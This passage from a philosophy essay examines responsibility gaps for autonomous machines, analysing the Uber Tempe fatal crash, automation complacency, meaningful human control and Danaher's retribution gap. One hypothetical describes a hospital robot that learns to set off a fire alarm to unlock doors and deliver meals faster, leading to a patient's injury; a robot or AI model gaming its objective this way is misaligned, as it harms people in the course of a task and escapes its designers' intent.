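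This is why it may be negligent not to provide a way to stop a machine. If the trainer could have taught the dog the better command in a week and didn't bother, he left bystanders with five times the risk to save a week's work. When the dog bites someone the handler could have protected with that command, the trainer can't excuse himself by saying that nobody could stop the dog, because the missing command is a reason to blame him.

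Some machines are better without a stop button, though. An airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide whether to stop it, and a stop button would only make it less reliable. The maker owes people a reasonable level of safety, and the power to interfere is one means of achieving it.

Miller (2025) argues in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* for a stricter rule for weapons. He would prohibit those that operate without any human supervision, but thinks some supervised weapons may be morally acceptable under restrictive conditions. If the supervisor is there to prevent wrongful attacks, those conditions should include enough time and information to do so. An officer who watches a screen and learns only afterwards whom the weapon has killed would technically meet a requirement for human supervision without making anyone safer.

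### Blame for the risk and blame for the death

Someone might object that a person who controls only a risk can be to blame only for the risk. Two handlers might each take a badly trained dog into a crowd, where one dog bites a child and the other bites nobody. The handlers made the same choice and took the same risk, so if blame depends on what they controlled, they seem to deserve equal blame, with none added for the child's injury.

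Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck, and they disagree about how to solve it. But it has little to do with machines, because it also arises for two drunk drivers, one of whom gets home safely while the other kills a pedestrian. Most people blame the second driver for the death as well as the drinking. A man who throws bricks off a motorway bridge doesn't control which car he hits, or whether he hits one at all. If he kills someone, though, he could hardly claim to be responsible only for the throwing.

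The objection is stronger if it is only about how much blame someone deserves. Lauwaert and Oimann compare two soldiers who each set out to kill a terror suspect. The first kills him with a working pistol. The second uses a semi-autonomous drone that identifies the wrong man because of a manufacturing fault, and he trusts it and gives the order to fire. Lauwaert and Oimann think most people would hold the second soldier responsible, but less so than the first, because he relied on the drone's information. The manufacturer may deserve the rest of the blame if it was careless. If it wasn't, nobody does, so people may blame the soldier for the death and still feel that it isn't enough.

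Lauwaert and Oimann go too far in the other direction when they say that people who take a risk accept responsibility for it and may face punishment if the harm occurs. Every careful motorist knows that she might hit a cyclist. If she does, through no fault of her own, we don't blame her, although she took the risk knowingly. Someone who knowingly takes a risk is blameworthy only if she shouldn't have taken it or should have taken it more carefully. Köhler's version is better because he asks how great the risk was and whether people took due care.

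### Harms that nobody could have named

Some kinds of harm are unforeseeable, and Lauwaert and Oimann concede that these may leave a responsibility gap. It is easy to foresee that a car may hit a cyclist, but harder to list what may go wrong with a machine that has many uses.

Köhler's point about recklessness doesn't fully deal with this problem. Anyone who uses something new knows that it might do harm in a way nobody has thought of. If that knowledge alone made a person reckless, nobody could innocently try a new medicine or a new oven.

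Suppose a hospital robot learns to deliver meals faster by bumping into a fire alarm button on its route, because the alarm unlocks the doors. During the evacuation, a patient falls and breaks her hip. The manufacturer had considered collisions and spilled soup, but not false alarms. That may excuse it for this incident, but not for a second one.

The manufacturer could not take a specific precaution against a trick it hadn't imagined, but it could take precautions that work without anyone knowing what will go wrong. It could try out the robot in an empty wing, have someone watch it for the first few weeks and give the staff an off switch. If it skipped a trial that would have revealed the trick, it can't excuse itself by saying that the harm was unforeseeable. An off switch is useful against problems nobody has thought of, so there is more reason to provide one when a machine's behaviour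 is hard to predict. In this case a switch would not have helped the patient, because the alarm was already ringing by the time anyone could have noticed what the robot was doing.

Now suppose the manufacturer did all of this and the trick never showed up in the trial. Then there seems to be nobody to blame for the broken hip. Köhler would call it an accident, while Matthias would say there is a responsibility gap.

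### Accident or gap?

Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2024), identify three main ways of dealing with the alleged gap. One is to call the cases accidents and treat the wish to punish someone as misguided. This only relabels the cases unless there is some way to tell an accident from a gap.

Himmelreich's definition of a responsibility gap could serve as a test. A gap arises when an agent that can't be morally responsible does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who had done it would have been. A landslide doesn't create a gap, because it is not an agent. The false fire alarm meets the definition, since we would blame a porter who set off the alarm to get through a door.

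A police dog can also create a responsibility gap under Himmelreich's definition. If a well-trained dog with a careful handler bites a child who is standing still, nobody is to blame, although we would blame a police officer who attacked the child. Himmelreich notes in a footnote that his definition seems to cover animals, and he wonders whether such gaps are a moral problem at all. People have long lived with dangerous animals without thinking that their bites raise this problem. Anyone who thinks that machines do raise it should explain how they differ from animals.

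Huzeyfe Demirtas (2025), in *AI responsibility gap*, accepts that there is no such difference. He holds that the gap is real but neither new nor troubling. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) also contains an argument that the gap isn't new, since it reduces to the problem of many hands and the question of whether groups can be responsible. That would not make it harmless, because a gap can still remain when many people contribute and each has a good excuse.

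In *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Champagne (2025) argues against Peter Königs, who also thinks that autonomous robots create gaps that need not worry us. Champagne replies that a harmless gap makes as little sense as a calamity that bothers nobody. If a gap is by definition the absence of something that ought to be there, he is right, and people who share Königs's view should use another word, such as Köhler's "accident". But the definition doesn't settle whether somebody ought to be to blame for the patient's broken hip.

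It is hard to see why there ought to be a culprit. A culprit would have to have behaved badly, and the patient would be no better off if the manufacturer had been careless. She may want compensation, an explanation and an assurance that it won't happen again, but she can have all of these without a culprit. She may still feel that someone deserves punishment, as Danaher fears. Oimann and Tollon point out that some philosophers, following Peter Strawson, think such reactions are what makes people responsible, and aren't merely responses to a responsibility people already have. But even they usually add that the reaction has to be fitting, and anger at a manufacturer who did everything right doesn't seem fitting.

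One reason to think machines might be more troubling than dogs is Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. If he is right, it is not enough to call the bombing of surrendering soldiers an accident. But soldiers have always killed some people by accident, for instance when a properly aimed shell has a hidden fault. Sparrow would need to explain why these deaths don't already make wars unjust, or show that autonomous weapons would make them much more common.

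The other reason, also about numbers, is that machines could take over a great many of the things humans do, whereas dogs do only a few, so harms that used to have culprits might come to have none. Suppose that drivers in some country kill 1,000 people a year and are at fault for 900 of the deaths. Self-driving cars replace them and kill 100 people a year, with nobody at fault. Far fewer people are now to blame, but nobody would bring back the careless drivers for that reason. It would be much worse if the cars also killed 1,000 people a year and nobody were at fault. But a manufacturer that kept selling such dangerous cars could hardly claim to have taken due care, since the more harm a machine does, the harder it is to believe that all of it was accidental.

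### Too many people to answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), thinks the real difficulty is an abundance of responsibility. He uses "responsibility" to mean answerability, a duty to explain and justify one's conduct to the people it has harmed. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

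Kiener's main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. We don't blame him, but we would think badly of him if he told the parents that it was just bad luck and had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he took care and meant no harm. He supports this with an idea from John Gardner, who held that a reason to do something doesn't disappear when we fail to do it. A father who can't take his children to the beach today as planned should take them tomorrow, or at least say sorry. Similarly, the driver could not protect the child, but he can still do the next best thing and answer to the parents.

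With AI, many people are in the lorry driver's position. Kiener imagines an engineer, Carol, whose software makes a car speed up when its sensors detect a clear road. The software occasionally mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The car's owner, Dan, has fitted tyres that save fuel but grip badly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. It would not have crashed with different software or different tyres. Carol and Dan both have to answer for the crash, and so may the testers, regulators and executives who contributed to it. Someone's contribution may affect how strong her duty to answer is, but not whether she has one. It isn't practical to call all these people to account, but it would be arbitrary and unfair to pick out only a few.

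One could object that answerability is not blame, so a gap in blame could remain. Kiener replies that if people reliably answered for the harm they caused, it is unclear why we would also need blame, unless their answers revealed that someone was at fault. This may be true of the child's parents, who may want above all to hear from the driver. But it doesn't show that anyone is to blame in the cases that worry Matthias. Kiener is better read as describing the substantial obligations people have to one another after what Köhler calls an accident.

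Kiener's view is less clear about people whose only connection with a harm is that they could have stopped it. He discusses Frankfurt's story, in which Jones acts on his own initiative while someone else stands ready to make him do it, and says that this other person didn't cause what Jones did and so isn't answerable for it. But that person was ready to bring the action about, not to prevent it. Someone whose job is to watch a machine and stop it in time clearly has a duty to guard against the harm. Whether she also helps to cause the harm by doing nothing depends on whether omissions can be causes, which Kiener leaves aside.

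## A safety driver who did not stop the car (Uber, 2018)

Rafaela Vasquez's job was to watch a self-driving car and stop it if something went wrong. On the night of 18 March 2018 she didn't stop it, and it killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had equipped the car, a Volvo, with an experimental driving system and was testing it on public roads. Vasquez could take control at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. The car therefore had what Nyholm would call supervised agency, but a person can have the power to take control without having a fair chance to use it.

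### The last six seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes to find their causes and does not assign blame. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 44 mph when its radar first detected Herzberg. The software and a camera inside the car recorded what happened next.

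| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle that is not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | The software reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes that it is stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
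| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognises an emergency and holds back from braking |
| About 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans to slow the car gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turns the steering wheel |

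The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it disregarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path from her past movement. It treated an unknown object as stationary and predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a marked crossing.

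Even after the software detected the emergency, it delayed its response for one second. Uber had programmed this delay to avoid false alarms whenever a situation called for very hard braking. It gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but no alarm alerted her when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake if braking within Uber's limits could still prevent a collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow down gradually, but it would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

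The Volvo had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The braking system avoided hitting her in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But a British organisation, Thatcham Research, found on a test track that a standard model either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

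### How much chance Vasquez had

Vasquez was looking down towards the bottom of the console for 34% of the time that the car was moving, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. According to the NTSB, her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole journey. Her lawyers later said that the show was playing on her own phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone on her knee (Newsday, 2023). She had told investigators that she was using the tablet on which operators recorded unusual events, but the tablet's records showed no such activity. Reading work messages would be a better excuse than watching television, especially if Uber expected operators to read them, but it still meant that nobody was watching the road.

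The board also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. She might not have noticed Herzberg when the radar detected her, because the car was coming out of a curve and drivers on a curve don't usually look beyond their own lane. But the road straightened 3.9 seconds before the impact, the street was lit, and Herzberg was then entering the next lane. From that point, the operator had up to 1.9 seconds to start braking as hard as possible and still stop in time.

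A supervisor who sees a woman in the road needs some of that time to decide whether the car is already dealing with it, a decision an ordinary driver doesn't face. Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent. If Vasquez had been watching and had given the car a second and a half to react, she would have had 0.4 seconds left to start braking. By the time the software recognised an emergency, it was too late to stop the car, though Vasquez could still have slowed it or perhaps swerved.

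Vasquez had a chance to prevent the death, but only if she was already watching and didn't trust the car for long. She had a clear view, the right training and a duty to look. How fair that chance was depends on how well anyone could be expected to keep watching.

### Why people watch reliable machines badly

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial control rooms. Designers automate a task because they think a machine will do it better than a person, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. But vigilance experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens. Operators also lose their skills through lack of practice, yet they have to take over just when something unusual has gone wrong.

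The NTSB calls the resulting inattention "automation complacency" and cites evidence of it from air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a passenger ship. People are worse at noticing a machine's failures when it seldom fails. An engineer who makes a car more reliable may therefore make its supervisor less likely to notice its failures, in which case safety will improve less than the engineer expects.

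Looking at the road may not be enough either. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Trent Victor and colleagues reported test-track experiments in which people supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour. Then the vehicle in front changed lanes and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 drivers still crashed into the object while looking at it. The researchers concluded that drivers also have to understand that they need to act. The drivers probably knew that a test track is safer than a street, so the proportion might differ in traffic. Still, the result suggests that banning phones would not have made Uber's operators dependable.

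Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin rely on the same weakness when they argue against blaming the users of self-driving cars for rare accidents. They add that a duty to keep watching would remove much of the car's benefit, because people who can't drive, such as blind people, could not use it alone.

Their argument applies only partly to Vasquez. She was an employee with at least three weeks' training, not a passenger going home, and everybody expected the experimental system to make mistakes. In her experience, though, serious mistakes were rare. She had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode. In the year and a half before Herzberg's death, Uber recorded 37 crashes and other incidents with its self-driving cars, and in 33 of these another vehicle hit Uber's car.

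Suppose a lifeguard sits alone by a quiet pool. If her mind wanders in the sixth hour and she notices a drowning swimmer ten seconds late, we would hesitate to blame her. We would blame her more readily if she had been reading her phone since morning. In either case, we would ask why the manager had left her on duty alone all day and never checked on her.

Vasquez is closer to the lifeguard with the phone. The NTSB describes her distraction as both deliberate and a typical effect of automation complacency, and these are compatible because boredom makes a phone more tempting. A lapse can be predictable and still be a cause, though the website Visual Expert objects that the NTSB contradicts its own evidence about supervisors when it concludes that her inattention caused the crash. The predictability of her lapse is a reason to blame her less and to consider the responsibility of whoever could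 have predicted it.

### What Uber knew

The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, with a high level of methamphetamine in her blood, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

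Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and another to take notes. It then replaced the second person with a tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. This gave the remaining operator more to do and left nobody beside her to notice if she stopped watching. Uber filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. The board found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

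Uber can't easily say that it didn't foresee what happened. It used motorised dummies to teach operators to look out for people crossing outside marked crossings, yet its software didn't allow for such people. It also knew that some operators used their phones. A single operator may be unlikely to look away at the wrong moment on a given night, but Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe. Like the manufacturer that sells a thousand risky machines, it had to expect that some operators would do so.

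After the crash, Uber made most of the changes that might have saved Herzberg. It changed its radars' frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, and made the software keep an object's movement history when reclassifying the object. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the point of impact. Uber also put a second person back in each car and installed cameras that raised an alarm when the operator looked away for several seconds.

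These changes don't prove that Uber was negligent beforehand, since some of them may have depended on something it learned only from the crash. But bringing back a second operator required no new knowledge, because Uber had used one until a few months earlier.

### One conviction

Fortune (2019) reported that Uber settled with Herzberg's family and closed its test programme in Arizona. The local prosecutors had worked with Uber before, so they passed the case to another county to avoid a conflict of interest. In a letter of 4 March 2019, that county's attorney, Polk (2019), wrote without giving reasons that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. Her decision does not rule out that the company was careless.

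After Uber was out of the case, the local prosecutors took it back, and in August 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, objected in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that the prosecutors had compared her with the driver of an ordinary car, and should have asked what a reasonable person would do when monitoring an automated one. This is the right comparison, but it helps her less than her lawyers suggest. A reasonable monitor might react slowly or trust the car too long, but she would not spend a third of the journey looking down, as Vasquez did.

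In July 2023, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Newsday quotes the prosecutor as saying she had "one job and one job only", to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that a crash was only a matter of time once Uber had put her in the car alone, which could be true even if the prosecutor was right.

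The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the position Vasquez was in a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that crumples in a collision to protect the people inside (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). When a complex automated system fails, the nearest human tends to take the blame, even if that person had little control over the system, and this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Elish's examples include the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France flight 447, after which people focused on the mistakes of the operators and pilots.

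The Tempe prosecutions fit this pattern, since only the person in the driving seat was convicted. But Elish's comparison suits an innocent operator best, and Vasquez wasn't innocent. The comparison also doesn't support the existence of a responsibility gap, because saying that too much blame has fallen on the nearest person implies that somebody further away deserves a share of it.

Elish's argument is more of a warning to Nyholm. One of Nyholm's five questions for finding the responsible person is who can currently take over or stop the car, and here that is Vasquez. A company could exploit this question by putting a person with a stop button in every machine and leaving her to take the blame. Nyholm's questions about who is better placed to monitor the car and who understands it give some protection, because they point towards Uber. The person with the button should bear the main responsibility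 only if whoever put her there gave her a reasonable chance of using it well.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, in which governments and campaigners agreed that humans should keep such control but not on what it was. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set out to define it. They argue that a human who is present and able to influence the machine may still lack meaningful control. She may not have the information to use her influence well, as when her only task is to press a button whenever a light comes on. She may also be unable to react properly in the circumstances, or may not know what the machine can really do.

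They adapt a theory of responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, for whom people control their actions if they can recognise reasons and act on them. A system under meaningful human control has to meet two conditions:

- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its surroundings.
- *Tracing*: it is always possible to trace the outcome back to at least one human involved in designing or operating the system.

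Uber's software failed the tracking condition. Its designers presumably wanted it not to run anyone over, wherever the person was crossing, and preferred a slow impact to a fast one. The software responded to neither reason, though it did respond to their wish to avoid braking hard for nothing. That wish was sensible, since in 25 of the recorded crashes another vehicle ran into the back of one of Uber's cars. But Uber gave it too much weight when it prevented the car from braking hard for a woman the car was about to hit.

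Vasquez was supposed to make up for what the software lacked. If she had been attentive, the car and its operator together might well have met the tracking condition, because she would have responded to a woman in the road. Meeting the condition therefore depended on her attention, and the red knob was useless without it.

The tracing condition is easier to meet. One can trace Herzberg's death to Vasquez, to the people who wrote the one-second delay into the software and to whoever decided that one operator was enough. The condition is harder to meet if one of these people must also have understood the system as a whole. The engineers knew that the software would rely on the operator in an emergency, but they may not have known how often operators looked at their phones. The supervisors could have found this out from the recordings, but they may not have known how the software handled emergencies.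 A safety manager could have put these facts together, but Uber had no dedicated one. It had given the task to its head of operations, who had no experience of safety management.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven present their conditions for meaningful human control as requirements for designers, and the conditions work better that way than as a test of who is to blame. If people were responsible only for machines under meaningful human control, a company could escape blame by designing a car so carelessly that it responded to nobody's reasons. Uber is open to blame partly because it put a car on the road that was not under meaningful human control.

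### A gap in control

Hindriks and Veluwenkamp think philosophers have been looking for the wrong gap. *Artificial agents* (Veluwenkamp and Hindriks 2024) defines a responsibility gap as a situation in which blame is fitting for something an artificial agent did, but no human can be blamed for it. They argue that no such situations exist, because either the harm was an accident or somebody is indirectly to blame, like a drunk who can't help what he does now but could have stayed sober.

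Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the machine lacks moral control, which is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine may have causal control over something dangerous, such as a two-tonne car driving through a town, without the moral control that it ought to have or at least imitate. They call this shortfall a control gap, and they think people have a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is acceptable. They suggest four ways to do so: making the machine a moral agent, giving humans meaningful control over it, engineering it to be safe, and using social control.

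At least three of these were available in Tempe. Uber could have improved human control by keeping the second operator and watching the recordings. As safety engineering, it could have left Volvo's emergency braking on once the radars no longer interfered with each other. Arizona could have required companies to submit a safety plan before testing, as the NTSB later recommended, and this presumably counts as social control. Nobody knows how to turn a car into a moral agent, which is the remaining option.

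The idea of a control gap has a practical advantage over that of a responsibility gap, because one can look for a control gap before anyone gets hurt, while a responsibility gap appears only after harm has occurred. Uber's cars had driven the same route about 50,000 times. The control gap was present every time a car drove it with a distracted operator and no emergency braking, even when no one was harmed.

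If people have a duty to close control gaps, we can still ask who is to blame for failing in that duty and whether they had an excuse. Their definition of a responsibility gap also doesn't settle the dispute with Matthias. For each case in which every human has a good excuse, they still have to show that the harm was an accident. They don't have to show this for Tempe, because neither Uber nor Vasquez has a good excuse.

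*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (Veluwenkamp, 2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others: epistemic responsibility gaps, where it is difficult to identify who is to blame, and control misalignments, where control is not distributed as it should be. The first concept usefully describes part of what happened at Uber. It is clear from the NTSB's report that the company neglected its operators, but much less clear which managers should have acted. An epistemic gap resembles the case of the unknown person who dropped the chewing gum, so it isn't a gap of the kind Matthias described. The second concept fits Vasquez's position, because Uber relied on her to prevent crashes while it kept control of the software, the staffing and the supervision that determined how likely she was to succeed.

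### A jury divides the blame

An American jury has since divided responsibility between a driver and a car company in a similar case. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a junction at about 62 mph and crashed into a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

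In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). It awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo, plus $200 million in punitive damages. McGee, like Vasquez, could have stopped the car if he had been looking. The jury evidently thought Tesla could be responsible too, even though McGee had the power to stop the car.

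The two cases ended differently partly because one was criminal and the other civil. A prosecutor has to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil jury can give each party a share of the responsibility. The 33% is not a measure of moral blame. But the jury also awarded punitive damages, which, unlike compensation under strict liability, are meant to punish, so it must have thought that Tesla had behaved badly.

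The verdict may still be overturned. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn it, saying the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) filed a brief supporting the company on 9 July. The same day, Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to throw out the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which also filed a brief that day, listed the appeal as pending.

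The Chamber argues that the verdict would wrongly give manufacturers a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. A court may accept this as a limit on legal liability, because companies need to know what the law requires of them. The argument is weaker as a moral excuse, because a whole industry can be careless. Uber could not have used it anyway, since automatic emergency braking was standard on the Volvo and Uber had switched it off.

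## A car that one party can stop and another can update

In Tempe, Rafaela Vasquez could stop the car, but only Uber could change its software. De Jong thinks this kind of division is a serious problem for the five questions Nyholm uses to find the responsible person. One person may be able to stop the car while another can update it, a third is best placed to watch it, and a fourth has decided how it should drive. Nyholm's questions then have different people as their answers, and he gives no rule for choosing among them.

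De Jong also objects that these people may not be working together. In Nyholm's bank robbery, the adult and the child carry out one plan, and the adult is in charge of it. But on a trip to the grocery store, the owner of a self-driving car chooses the destination and the car company determines the route. Suppose the car crashes on the way just because it was in the wrong place at the wrong time. Neither the owner nor the company was giving the other orders, and their interests may conflict. De Jong sees two collaborations, one between the owner and the car and another between the programmers and the car. She concludes that the humans may not be jointly responsible for what the car does.

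This matters for Nyholm because he derives people's responsibility from their part in a collaboration. Köhler avoids the difficulty because he holds that the owner and the company have separate duties, like the handler and the trainer of a police dog, who may never have met. But someone still has to work out what each party's duties were and who neglected them.

### Two cars compared

The first of two imaginary cars belongs to a private owner, who sits in the driver's seat and can take over, while the manufacturer sends updates over the internet. The second is a driverless taxi. Its operator employs control-room staff who can tell it to pull over, and a separate company develops its software.

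| Question | Private car | Driverless taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Who can stop it? | The owner | The control-room staff, and the passenger if there is a stop button |
| Who can update it? | The manufacturer, though the owner may be able to postpone an update | The software developer |
| Who monitors it? | The owner sees the road, and the manufacturer sees data from all its cars | The control-room staff, who each watch several taxis, and the developer, who sees data from the whole fleet |
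| Whose preferences does it follow? | The owner chooses the destination, and the manufacturer chooses the driving style | The passenger chooses the destination, and the developer and the operator choose the driving style |
| Who understands it? | The manufacturer's engineers, and the owner only in outline | The developer's engineers, while the control-room staff know mainly what to do when a taxi gets stuck |

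If one company both developed and operated the taxi, most of the answers in the right-hand column would be that company, as they were for Google's crash with the bus. If one company developed the taxi and another operated it, the taxi would have the same problem as the private car.

The private owner can see the cyclist in front of her, which is the information she needs to brake. The manufacturer can decide on an update because it can see that forty of its cars have passed cyclists too closely this month. This division of labour is sensible as long as each of them gets the information in time. It works less well in the control room if the video arrives two seconds late, or if the operator never forwards passengers' complaints to the developer.

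Who is to blame for an accident can vary even when the answers in the table stay the same. Suppose the private car passes too close to a cyclist and knocks him down. If the manufacturer knew about the forty near misses but was saving the correction for its next regular update, the manufacturer is to blame. If it had sent out the correction three weeks earlier with an urgent warning, and the owner kept postponing the installation because she didn't want to be without the car for an hour, the owner is to blame. If there had been no near misses, the manufacturer had tested the car thoroughly, and the owner had no time to react, apparently nobody is to blame.

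### Danaher's retribution gap

De Jong's argument draws on the retribution gap, which John Danaher (2016) introduced in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*. Danaher argues that when people suffer harm, they look for somebody who deserves punishment. In experiments, people punish those who break a group's norms even to their own disadvantage, and they base the punishment more on what the offender deserves than on what would deter others. As robots take over more activities, they will cause more harm, so people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But robots lack the mental capacities that would make them deserve punishment, and the makers often will not deserve it either. This leaves a wish for retribution with no suitable target. After Elaine Herzberg's death, people in a city near Phoenix threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, apparently in retaliation.

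Danaher holds that a manufacturer deserves retributive blame only if it intended the harm or was reckless or grossly negligent. A manufacturer whose negligence was only ordinary can therefore be to blame for a crash without deserving punishment, so there can be a retribution gap where there is no responsibility gap.

He adds that even if the makers deserve some blame, it may be too little to match the harm. Large teams build sophisticated robots, and no member controls the finished product, so each may bear only a small share of the blame. Compensation doesn't solve this, because the victim may still feel that nobody has been held to account for the wrong.

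People might try to satisfy the wish by punishing the machine. Danaher gives the example of Basil Fawlty, the hotel owner in a British sitcom, who thrashes his broken-down car with a branch. In one experiment, people blamed a delivery robot more when it was more autonomous, and less when it explained what it was doing. But Danaher thinks designing robots to attract blame would only trick people into believing they had found a culprit, and companies might do it to protect themselves.

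Danaher concedes that a strict believer in retribution has no reason to see a gap here, since nobody who deserves punishment is escaping it. The gap is between the punishment people want and what would be right. Kraaijeveld, in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2020), goes further and challenges the retributive intuitions themselves. Whether or not he is right, the wish to punish can do harm if it leads people to pick a scapegoat, which is one of Danaher's main worries.

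### Commanders for robots

One way to fill the retribution gap would be to treat the heads of a robotics company like military commanders, who take responsibility for what their troops do when carrying out orders. Google's senior managers, for instance, would answer for whatever the company's robots did after release. Knowing this in advance would give them a reason to be careful and to build in kill switches, and Danaher thinks it would also make them more suitable targets for blame.

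He finds three difficulties with this proposal, which de Jong summarises:

- It may conflict with people's sense of justice. If nobody could have anticipated a crash, it seems unfair to punish a manager in proportion to the harm. But if the law makes exceptions for such cases, there is again too little blame to match the harm.
- It may discourage companies from developing useful robots.
- It needs a chain of command, whereas loose networks of companies, with nobody clearly in charge, often develop robots.

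De Jong leaves the second difficulty aside because it doesn't affect how to allocate responsibility. The first is the most serious for anyone who cares about blame. Announcing a rule in advance can't make a manager guilty of something she had no way of preventing, although it can make it fair for her to pay.

Real commanders have more protection than this. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a military commander is responsible for her troops' crimes only if she had effective control over the troops, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Under a similar rule for companies, a manager who ignored forty near misses would be responsible. The rule wouldn't fill the responsibility gap when nobody could have known, because it includes both the control condition and the knowledge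 condition.

### A gap or many hands?

De Jong interprets Nyholm as assigning command responsibility, in the right proportions, to everyone who plays a key part. She sees two obstacles. The shares of blame have to add up to an appropriate total, and someone has to find out who is responsible for what when the people involved belong to different organisations. She admits this resembles the problem of many hands, but thinks it is worse with robots because one robot can take part in several collaborations at once.

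Neither obstacle shows that nobody is to blame, just as the difficulty of dividing the blame for the Zeebrugge ferry disaster did not show that nobody was. Shares of blame need not reach a certain total, because a harm does not come with a fixed quantity of blame. When two people plan a murder together, for example, each is fully to blame. If ten engineers each make a slight mistake and a cyclist dies, each may be slightly to blame, with no blame left over for anyone else. The cyclist's family may feel that this is far too little for a death, but that is at most a retribution gap.

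Nyholm's best answer to de Jong is therefore to examine each party's excuse. In the Tempe case, dividing the powers to stop and update the car between Vasquez and Uber excused neither of them.

De Jong's best reply would be that dividing the powers can create good excuses. Suppose the taxi's developer changes its software to brake later, which is safe because the camera can spot a cyclist 60 metres away. That same week, the camera's supplier sends an update that helps the camera see in fog but reduces its range at dusk to 40 metres. Each company has tested its own update carefully, and neither knows about the other's. That evening a taxi hits a cyclist. Each company can say that its change was safe, given what it reasonably believed about the other's product. If a single company had made both changes without testing them together, we would call it careless.

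This is a much better case for a gap than the trip to the grocery store. But someone let two companies update the same taxi separately, and whoever allowed this should have made sure that somebody tested the updates together. De Jong notes that the company that assembles a car's parts is currently considered the key player, and she thinks autonomous cars might change this. If so, people who agree to the new arrangement without putting anyone in charge can be blamed for that.

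A gap could remain if everyone had good reason to think somebody competent was checking. For example, the operator might have hired a respected testing firm that did its work properly and still missed the problem at dusk. So de Jong has shown how the problem of many hands can become a responsibility gap, but not that dividing the powers over a car is enough to produce one.

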